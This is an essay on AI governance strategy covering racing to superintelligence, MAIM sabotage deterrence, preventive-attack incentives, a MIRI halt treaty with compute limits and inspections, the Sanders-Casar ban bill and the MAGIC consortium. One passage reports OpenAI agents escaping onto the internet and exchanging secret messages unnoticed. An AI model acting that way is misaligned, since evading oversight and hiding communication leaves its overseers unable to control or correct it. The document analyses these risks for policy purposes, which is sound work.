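Tegmark wrote in 2025 that the AI safety community had increasingly split into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members usually argue that superintelligence is inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B doesn't want anyone to race to it. By this description, Amodei and Aschenbrenner both belong in Camp A, even though they disagree about whether to nationalize the labs. Views can also differ within Camp B, because a person can oppose a race and still want chip controls to slow China down.

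The dispute became much more public on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares started trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the organizers also say that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The share sale still raised over $81 billion.

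Tegmark signed the statement, as did Nate Soares of MIRI and several leaders of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed. In 2024, Tegmark had listed him among the people who would welcome smarter machines replacing humanity. Signatories with such different aims can't share a view on the entente strategy. The statement mentions neither China nor democracy, and a signatory could consistently support a national project, a worldwide halt, or making models freely available to everyone.

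Amodei had already answered some of these charges. He argued in January that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. In June he defended the weaker commitments, writing that companies can't tell in advance which precautions will matter, so a rigid list could waste 95 percent of the effort on things that matter very little. That is a decent reason to rewrite a list of tests, but a poor one to drop a promise to pause, because a company makes such a promise expecting to be tempted later.

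Soares challenged the first answer the day after the statement appeared, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He isn't sure whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He complains that Amodei changed the subject when the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked in September whether AI could kill all humans, and that the closest Amodei came to answering was to call the chance that things go wrong "not all that high".

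The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows Anthropic closely, is more ambivalent. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he credits the company with taking bold stands that required substantial sacrifice and with having a relatively strong safety culture, though he still considers it inadequate. He thinks Anthropic looks great to people who believe its approaches, applied with enough care and competence, can solve the technical problems. If the problems are well beyond those approaches, he writes, things look grim for everyone, whichever company or country is ahead.

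## Would a national project militarize AI and provoke an attack?

A government project would give control of the most capable AI to people whose job includes preparing for war. Critics fear that these people would prioritize weapons, secrecy and dominance over safety and civilian benefits. They also fear that a rival government would see the project as a threat to its survival and attack before the project succeeded. Either could happen without the other. A project meant only to cure diseases could still alarm the Chinese government, because the same AI could design weapons. A secret weapons program might not provoke anyone until it worked.

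### Defense first, civilian uses later

Aschenbrenner expects the effort to be "integrally a defense project," though perhaps not in name. He writes that it will have to re-equip the American armed forces within a few years. It would start with defenses against the new weapons he expects AI to make possible, and civilian uses would follow once the most dangerous period was over. He points out that Boeing built the B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military before it used the technology for the 707 airliner, and that private nuclear power came after the bomb.

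AI has developed in the opposite order. Companies already sell it to the public, so a defense project would have to withhold the newest models from hospitals, laboratories and businesses that expect to get them. It also isn't clear who would declare the dangerous period over, since the officials who did so would give up their own monopoly.

A defense project would presumably pay for alignment research, at least on obedience, because commanders have no use for a weapon that ignores orders. They would have less reason to let outside researchers examine the system, or to ask whether their orders were good for anyone else. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. They think this could end in catastrophe even if the AI is aligned.

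They also worry that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. Several governments have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. But the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that partly automated retaliation, and a weaker state that is losing ground might want one like it. An American project could therefore make other countries' nuclear weapons more dangerous even if it changed nothing about America's own.

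Supporters can reply that private labs already serve militaries. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's models when the two fell out in early 2026, so keeping the labs private doesn't keep AI out of war. But a lab inside a defense project can't turn down military work the way a company with other customers can. Nationalization might therefore affect labs' ability to refuse more than it affects what armies get.

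### Why a rival might strike first

Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that the United States has merged its AI labs and is filling a guarded site with chips. Chinese leaders conclude that the project could reach superintelligence first, and they don't believe American promises about how the government would use it. They also think American dominance would be permanent, because superintelligence could neutralize China's nuclear weapons and leave the country unable to resist. If sabotage or even war looks better to them than permanent subordination, they have a reason to attack while they still can.

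The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. Let *q* be the probability, in the rival's eyes, that waiting ends in permanent subordination, and let *r* be the chance that an attack would prevent this. Count subordination as a loss of 1, and let *c* be the expected cost of the attack itself, including retaliation. Waiting then costs *q*, while attacking costs *c* + *q*(1 − *r*), because the attack may fail. Attacking is cheaper when

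*c* < *qr*.

Suppose a rival rates the harm of being subordinated at 1 and the expected harm to itself from launching a cyberattack at 0.05. If the cyberattack has a 20 percent chance of working, it makes sense once the rival thinks subordination is more than 25 percent likely. Missile strikes on data centers might have a 70 percent chance of working, but if the risk of nuclear war raises the expected harm to 0.6, the rival would have to think subordination is about 86 percent likely. These values are invented, but they show why a rival might sabotage a project at a much lower perceived risk of subordination than it would need to bomb one.

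The formula leaves out timing, which makes the situation worse. If an attack will soon become impossible, a government that would rather wait for better information has to decide immediately. Aschenbrenner predicts that at first "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", because countries will have only a limited time to disable an enemy's data centers before that enemy develops something like an impenetrable missile defense. Such a defense would be among the most threatening things the project could build, so starting with defensive uses might not reassure anybody.

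He wants the government to protect the data centers and gain a clear lead. Once the United States was obviously going to win, it would offer its adversaries a deal, partly to avoid what he calls "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. That timing looks bad, because a rival would then have the most to fear and the least time left to act, and the crisis the offer was meant to prevent would already have begun.

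The argument has some historical support. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars because they feared a rival's growing power, and that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. But they add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and that cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a program. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, gives a framework of the variables that affect the risk of preventive war. Rendall and colleagues cite it when they say it's hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

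A war might also start over Taiwan's chip factories. Aschenbrenner compares their location to having most of the world's uranium in Berlin in 1960.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang think governments could turn this danger into a form of deterrence. Their March 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, predicted that no superpower would stand by while a rival built superintelligence. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

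The paper describes a series of escalating responses. A government would begin with espionage, then covertly sabotage a rival's training runs, and then launch open cyberattacks. If these failed, it could strike data centers, and eventually targets unrelated to AI. The rival could back down at each step. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* applies this logic to both sides. Washington might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers, and Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might threaten the same against American ones.

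MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but it relies on preemption rather than on retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation of AI without human researchers. They hope the threat will give states several years to agree on inspections.

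*Superintelligence Strategy* opposes an AI Manhattan Project because the plan assumes that rivals would accept permanent inferiority or a risk of extinction. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that other states could see a bid for total dominance through superintelligence as an act of war, and that sabotaging it would be self-defense. Even an ally that trusted American intentions would have reason to worry, since an AI that escaped American control would endanger the ally too.

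### Could anyone see the red line, or enforce it?

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) will work. They argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it lacks what made nuclear deterrence effective, because nobody knows exactly where the red line is, how close a rival is to it, or who carried out an attack.

David Abecassis examined the red line most closely, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, using a seven-part test for successful deterrence whose criteria include whether the red line is easy to monitor and whether the threatened harm outweighs the gains from crossing it. He found that a ban on fully automated AI research would come dangerously late, because the same AIs could write ordinary software one day and a cyberweapon the next. A country could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. AI took over most of the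 coding at the major AI companies in this way, and a rival could not have identified the day it started.

He also noticed that MAIM's reasoning is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but they need something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Jason Ross Arnold makes a related criticism in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He argues that MAIM depends on countries reliably observing each other's progress, which is harder than its proponents acknowledge.

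Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) counters that the work happens inside commercial clouds, where outsiders struggle to monitor it. Both claims are plausible, because a satellite can find a building without revealing whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to design a new model. A separate government site would make this easier to judge, since it would have few ordinary customers whose use could mask model development.

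Even an attacker who knew exactly when to act might not stop the project. Developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games he cites, the American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other covertly and both keep advancing, but more slowly, though he admits the sample is small. If a cyberattack has a 5 percent chance of preventing subordination instead of 20 percent, the attack in the earlier example is never worth launching, unless the delay gives the attacker time to catch up.

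Threats of larger attacks are less credible. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, wrote an early critique of MAIM with two colleagues. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), he says that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack could also prevent it. Mazarr and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other so intensely that a misunderstanding could start a war.

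Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these dangers would arise in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM is at least meant to make them manageable. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence can work with vague red lines, since nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though nobody knows precisely which attacks would bring a nuclear response. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because a blackout is obvious, whereas a government could argue for months about whether a rival's research had become fully automatic.

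They have a better answer to the complaint that sabotage only causes delay. Delay can be useful even if it doesn't stop anyone, because a rival that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, and its reaction to small attacks reveals how determined it is. But this is a more modest benefit than deterrence, and it assumes the rival will see a small attack as a warning rather than the start of a war.

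### Is a protected project safer?

MAIM's supporters and its critics at RAND give nearly opposite advice about security. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its AI systems so that nobody could hope to destroy them in a first strike. He also wants it to formally promise not to attack Chinese AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, and compares this to the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

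This dispute matters because better security is one of the main reasons to want a national project. Barnett and Scher point out that a standoff based on sabotage needs security good enough to keep AI from terrorists, but poor enough for rival states to see and interfere with each other's progress. A project that Chinese spies couldn't infiltrate would end that standoff.

Strong security might improve stability, because a country that can't stop the project gains nothing by attacking it. But security takes time to build, and a rival would know that its chance to stop the project was disappearing. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting the leaders or stealing their models. Stealing a model is a peaceful alternative to bombing a data center, even though Americans would dislike it. A government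 that wanted RAND's kind of stability would do best to improve security before a rival thought superintelligence was close. This is an argument for starting early, but it applies equally to private data centers.

### Would superintelligence bring dominance?

The fear that a rival would attack first assumes the rival believes it could never recover from falling behind in AI. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), doubts that AI would let a country disarm a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues report that he thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. An attacker would also need great confidence in any plan to destroy an enemy's submarines and missile launchers, because a few surviving weapons could destroy the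 attacker's cities.

An advantage might not last either. Lawfare points out that weapons have spread quickly to other countries able to build them, and expects AI to spread faster because digital technology is easier to copy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* that theft could also erase a lead, and they expect governments to consider sabotage and missile strikes too. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, with large gains in some fields and small ones in others, so that no single moment offers anyone total control.

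Technological superiority also doesn't guarantee victory. The United States was far ahead of the Taliban in every kind of military technology, and it still left Afghanistan in 2021 with the Taliban back in power. It was fighting for limited aims and wasn't willing to do whatever winning required. Most wars are limited in this way, so a country could have much better AI than its rivals and still fail to get its way.

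That is a good reason not to design a whole national security policy around total war. It's less reassuring to a government that fears being disarmed, because losing its nuclear weapons would be nothing like a limited war. Fearon's argument addresses that fear directly, but it assumes that people can foresee what a superintelligence might invent. Rendall and colleagues compare trying to foresee this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

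Mistaken fears can also start wars, and Mazarr concedes that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality. But he thinks leaders will probably notice that progress is gradual, which would calm them, and by early 2026 he saw no sign that either government was thinking in terms of sudden defeat.

Aschenbrenner's case for urgency is that a lead of months could be decisive, but a Chinese official who believed him would have a strong reason to recommend sabotage. *The Manhattan Trap* makes the same objection to racing in general. A supporter of a national project who answered with Fearon's doubts would make an attack seem less likely, but would also weaken the case for the project.

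### Does it matter who runs the project?

Supporters can answer that China would react to American AI whether the government or private companies were building it. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion, which is what MAIM is meant to deter. China might therefore attack private labs too, so only the extra risk from nationalization counts against it.

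That extra risk comes partly from what a national project would signal. A company can claim it wants to sell software, although this is less convincing when its chief executive calls for military superiority over autocracies, as Amodei has. A government that created a defense project to win a race to superintelligence would remove most of the doubt about its aims, possibly years before the technology worked. In the earlier example, missile strikes become worthwhile for the rival if the project's founding raises the rival's estimate of its chance of being subordinated from 50 to 90 percent.

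On the other hand, if the government's defenses reduce a missile strike's chance of success from 70 to 60 percent, a strike stops being worthwhile at any level of fear. A visible state project might also deter attackers better than a private one. The president could put air defenses around the site and announce that the United States would treat sabotage of it as an attack on the country. The difference might be greatest for cyberattacks, since governments rarely retaliate strongly when foreign hackers damage a private company. But they don't always retaliate strongly for attacks on themselves either. For example, the United States didn't go to war over the theft of its security clearance files.

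A merger could also reduce the number of targets. Several labs that rent data centers across many regions are harder to disable than one enormous site. The government could spread its computing over several places and lose some efficiency, but under Aschenbrenner's plan it would still have to bring the core researchers together.

A government has one important advantage over a company because it can make commitments to other governments. Aschenbrenner's offer to countries that give up their own projects includes a promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them. Washington could make such an offer before it merged the labs, without waiting until it was about to win. Hendrycks and Khoja think American assurances alone would not reassure Russia, so the promise would probably need to be backed by inspections. The government would then have to admit foreign inspectors to a site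 it had built largely to keep out foreign spies.

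## Should governments stop the development of superintelligence instead?

An international halt would forbid every state from having a secret superintelligence project, and a government with no such project to protect would find it easier to admit foreign inspectors.

In late 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and strong public support. A year earlier, *A Narrow Path*, a plan associated with the campaign group ControlAI, had proposed measures meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. MIRI's governance researchers have gone further and drafted a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*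 at a 2026 conference on AI safety.

Their main reason for stopping is that nobody, including the regulators who would have to license a superintelligence, knows how to align one. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. They think a 10 percent chance is enough to justify a halt, because the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. But a high risk justifies a halt only if the halt would lower it, and an agreement that collapsed after a few years might leave more countries with the chips and the motive to race.

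### Four scenarios and one recommendation

Barnett and Scher compare four ways that governments might respond to advanced AI. Under "off switch and halt", countries build the means to stop frontier AI everywhere and eventually use them. The second is a US national project. Under "light-touch", private companies keep developing AI with little interference. Under "threat of sabotage", states hold each other back, much as they would under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on the four catastrophes they want to avoid.

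| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They reject the national project because too many difficult things have to go right. The United States would have to keep its lead, avoid sabotage and war, keep the technology from spreading, control an intelligence explosion, and then turn its technical superiority into stable control over everyone else. If each of these five steps had an 80 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the whole plan would have a 33 percent chance. (The 80 percent is only for illustration. Barnett and Scher think it would take a miracle for the resulting superintelligence to be aligned.)

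They don't think the light-touch scenario can last. Like Aschenbrenner, they expect hostile states to steal the labs' models. They think releasing very capable models publicly would help terrorists make biological weapons, which are much easier to use than to defend against. They also expect governments to intervene once private companies have AI that can design new weapons of mass destruction.

They doubt that the sabotage scenario would be stable, for much the same reasons as MAIM's critics. They also suspect that it would require so much shared monitoring that it would end up resembling an off switch.

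For now, they ask governments only to build the off switch, meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools needed to stop dangerous AI projects, and to decide later whether to use it. Someone who doubts that AI will escape human control could still want these tools for dealing with terrorists. A halt might last decades, until researchers understood AI well enough to proceed.

The table makes a halt look better than it should. Its first row seems to describe a halt that works, since Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a separate drawback, while the national project's row includes the many ways that project could fail. A halt also needs several difficult things to go right, starting with an agreement between Washington and Beijing. The ratings are good evidence that a working halt would be safer than a national project, but they don't show which one a government is more likely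 to achieve.

Barnett and Scher also concede that centralizing AI development could help with a later halt. They list a centralized ability to apply safeguards among the national project's advantages, and they think such a project could switch to a halt if continuing looked too dangerous. They even ask how the United States could concentrate more AI development on its own territory without speeding it up. A longer lead would let the United States pause at home first, which would allow more time for negotiations and show other governments that it took the danger seriously.

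They still prefer to achieve a halt by treaty. A national project that imposed a halt after winning the race would hold unilateral power over the rest of the world, and they consider a jointly enforced agreement much less likely to serve a dictator. The project would also have to win, or nearly win, before it could stop anyone else.

### What a halt would forbid

A halt has to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in perhaps six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Under the draft, the two countries would therefore hold the first seats on an executive council, which they could later enlarge. They would be expected to bring in nearly every other country by offering security guarantees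 and access to AI for permitted uses, and by imposing sanctions if necessary.

The central rule limits the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal everywhere. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and supervision, and below 10²² it could train without either. The ceiling is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times as many operations. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. People could continue to use existing models, and developers could still build specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

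Supporters of a halt don't want to wait, because developers can't reliably tell in advance when a model will become dangerous. It's also much easier to prevent someone from training a dangerous model than to control everyone who might run a copy of one.

The most controversial rule bans some AI research. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on computing alone would soon stop working. Historically, better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After *n* years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would therefore take

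10²⁴ / 3ⁿ.

This falls below 10²² in a little over four years. A developer could then, without permission, train a model as capable as the ones the agreement originally banned. Progress could also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing to about a seventh, which amounts to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

### How inspectors would check

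Inspectors would start with the chips, because frontier training takes thousands of them and only a few companies make them. New chips would be fairly easy to track from the factory. To find the chips already in use, governments would combine sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, tips from whistleblowers, spying and surprise inspections. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding some chips.

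Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to tell whether the chips were training a new model or only running an existing one. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this work.

The limit of 16 chips leaves a little room for cheating. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster is therefore a minor problem at first, but it becomes a serious one if training methods keep improving, so the chip rules depend on the research ban.

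Research is harder to check because there is less to see. Scher and colleagues hope that interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers would be enough, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that monitored training runs used approved methods, because a new method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

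A staged version of the draft begins with transparency and other confidence-building measures and adds restrictions as political support grows. Members would respond to violators first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then turn to other ways of disrupting a dangerous project. They might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a track record of success over several years and most experts agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Another possible condition for lifting them is a single development project under global monitoring, similar to what supporters of joint development want to build much sooner.

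### The temptation to break out

Aschenbrenner objects to treaties on the grounds that a few months' lead could decide everything, and his objection applies to this one too. Each government would be strongly tempted to restart its program and have to fear that its rival was about to do the same. In his view, any government that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also understand what it could gain by building it first.

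Supporters of a halt have two main replies. The first is that a country can't easily hide a frontier training run, because the run needs so many chips and so much power. The second, as in Tegmark's "suicide race" argument, is that a government that fears losing control of superintelligence has little reason to build it in secret.

The game from the discussion of the entente strategy shows how these replies work together. In that game, mutual restraint was worth 8 to each country, a superintelligence that its builder controlled was worth 10, and one that escaped control was worth 0. Suppose a country now breaks the agreement and has a probability *u* of finishing before anyone stops it. If others do stop it, it ends up with 5, because it faces sanctions and nobody trusts it anymore. With *p* again standing for the chance that the winner controls what it builds, cheating is worth

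10*pu* + 5(1 − *u*).

A government that is certain of staying in control should cheat if it has more than a 60 percent chance of finishing. If it puts its chance of control at 90 percent, that threshold rises to 75 percent. At 80 percent or below, cheating is never worthwhile, even if nobody is watching. These payoffs are invented too, but they suggest that inspections don't have to be perfect if governments are frightened enough of losing control.

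But each government would act on its own estimate of *p*, and one overconfident government could break the agreement. The estimate should also rise if the halt allows progress on alignment. After ten years of good alignment research, a government might reasonably believe that it could control a superintelligence. Fear would then no longer hold the agreement together, so inspections would have to be at their most effective.

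Even perfect inspections wouldn't stop a government from expelling the inspectors and using the chips on its territory for a crash program. Scher and colleagues accept that this could leave other countries little time to respond. If the world destroyed its AI chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the draft leaves the chips in place so that people can continue to use existing AI. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that good inspections and determined enforcement would be enough against rogue states, but they offer less of a solution if the rogue state is the United States or China. Sanctions would probably work too slowly against either one, and sabotage or force would bring back the dangers of MAIM.

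Secret state projects pose a different problem for a halt. Scher and colleagues think large hidden AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build some as they realize how superintelligence would affect their power. Barnett and Scher add that some AI chips may sit inside sensitive military sites, where no country would want foreign inspectors. The draft agreement's supporters admit that leaders might one day have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves. A false suspicion of a secret project could force that choice as easily as a real one.

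AI that does AI research may be the hardest problem for a halt. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone has trained such a system, and they warn that otherwise governments would also have to control how people use existing models. Such a system may already exist. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. The plan to monitor the few people who can do frontier research works much less well if a model anyone may run can do that research too. A halt that began now would probably have to be more intrusive than the one in the draft.

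### How much power the state would need

Under a halt, AI companies would keep their buildings, chips and shareholders. But the government would know where every large group of chips was, put inspectors in private data centers, approve medium-sized training runs and forbid larger ones. It would also interview researchers about their work and punish them for doing prohibited research. Because its owners couldn't decide whether to train its next model, a frontier lab would lose much of what it would lose through nationalization.

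Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the current path is worse because it might leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. They also note that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts the publication of nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance. This is a good argument against leaving the labs alone, but a weaker one against keeping them private under strong democratic rules, which would need fewer new powers than a halt.

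For people who distrust the state, a halt has one big advantage over a national project. The power to close data centers is dangerous, but a president would still need inspectors, police and courts to carry out orders, whereas a president with an obedient superintelligence would not. Tegmark's tool AI plan would also give regulators the power to stop frontier development.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

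In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed giving the US government many of these powers. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

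The sponsors argue that AI is already escaping its developers' control. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), describes a July incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology became too dangerous for their safeguards. The bill would replace those promises with a law the companies couldn't rewrite.

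A summary by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because it includes AI that only matches human performance, this definition would cover much of what most people call AGI. When the sponsors released the bill itself three weeks later, the Associated Press reported that the ban covered systems that exceed human ability (Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

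Even with that narrower definition, the bill covers systems much less capable than superintelligence. It bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying an AI system that has any one of six "precursor" traits, which include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to deceive humans, and to help design weapons of mass destruction. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that the sponsors say current models can automate research, so the bill would apparently outlaw models that people already use. He also objects that people could go to prison for reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

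If Schlangen reads the bill correctly, it would restrict existing models more than MIRI's draft treaty, which tries to keep them available. But the treaty's reasoning supports some of those restrictions, since it calls for controls on running any model that can substantially automate AI research.

A more basic weakness of a ban in one country is that it wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wants a federal AI agency and could accept a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban (Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The six-month estimate by Scher and colleagues supports his objection to acting alone. Roll Call reported that when people in the industry objected to a mandatory pause without an international agreement, Casar answered that no other industry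 gets to set its own tolerance for risk. That is a fair answer to companies that prefer voluntary promises, but it doesn't deal with China. Barnett and Scher have a better answer, that pausing first could make a treaty easier to negotiate, though it would have to work quickly.

Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. President Trump made the opposite case the day before the sponsors released the text, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promising to keep the country's lead over China. Barnett and Scher warn that evidence of danger that persuades some people often doesn't persuade others at all, and they consider getting key decision makers to agree the hardest part of building an off switch.

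The bill is in tension with Sanders's plan for a government stake in AI companies, which would pay Americans $1,000 a year. A long halt would probably destroy much of that stake's value, and voters who received yearly checks from AI companies might resent a government that shut down those companies' most profitable research.

The bill has not advanced since September, when it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. On December 2, Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech, but only the president can formally do that, and no vote followed (Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). He plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. It would still need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

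Casar has suggested starting with a "skinny bill" that bans only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it. Such a ban would target the start of an intelligence explosion. But the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, according to Reason. Lawmakers would have to decide how much help from AI a company's researchers could accept before their work became a crime.

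## Could several countries build it in a joint project?

Supporters of a multilateral project want several governments to build AGI together without a long halt first. They mostly compare their plan with a national project, in which one government would make decisions for everyone, frighten its rivals, and possibly gain power that nobody could take back.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if the intelligence explosion is large enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, because its board would decide what the AI obeys and the AI could overpower everyone else. With several governments on the board, the others could resist if one became authoritarian. But a coalition would be harder for outsiders to restrain. Other countries might check a purely American project by withholding chipmaking equipment, whereas a coalition could contain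 the whole chip supply chain. Its members would have to rely much more on checks inside the project, so the voting rules would matter a great deal.

### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the most ambitious version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. A treaty organization would run the world's only advanced AI facility, and its members would ban everyone else from training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the same ceiling as in MIRI's later draft treaty. Private companies could still build narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud. Cloud companies would block larger runs, and members would deny AI chips to countries that stayed out.

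MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. It would slowly move on to more capable systems only after that succeeded, and if it couldn't prove a system safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit they have little evidence that safer designs will work. They also see a danger that a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model could leak and make the largest models much more capable, so MAGIC would vet results before sharing them even with researchers from member countries.

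The site would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, and have no internet connection. Any country could join, and the United States and China might lead the effort together. Members would share the benefits equitably, starting with scientific results such as medical discoveries, which cost almost nothing to pass on. Hausenloy and colleagues expect wide membership to conflict with security, so most members would never see the most sensitive research.

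The MAGIC proposal sets political feasibility aside and includes no voting rule or ownership shares. This is a serious gap, since members would have no agreed way to decide whether to build a superintelligence. MAGIC would also need a worldwide ban to work, so it has all the verification problems of a halt. Miotti argued for a ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026).

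### Intelsat and its proposed successor

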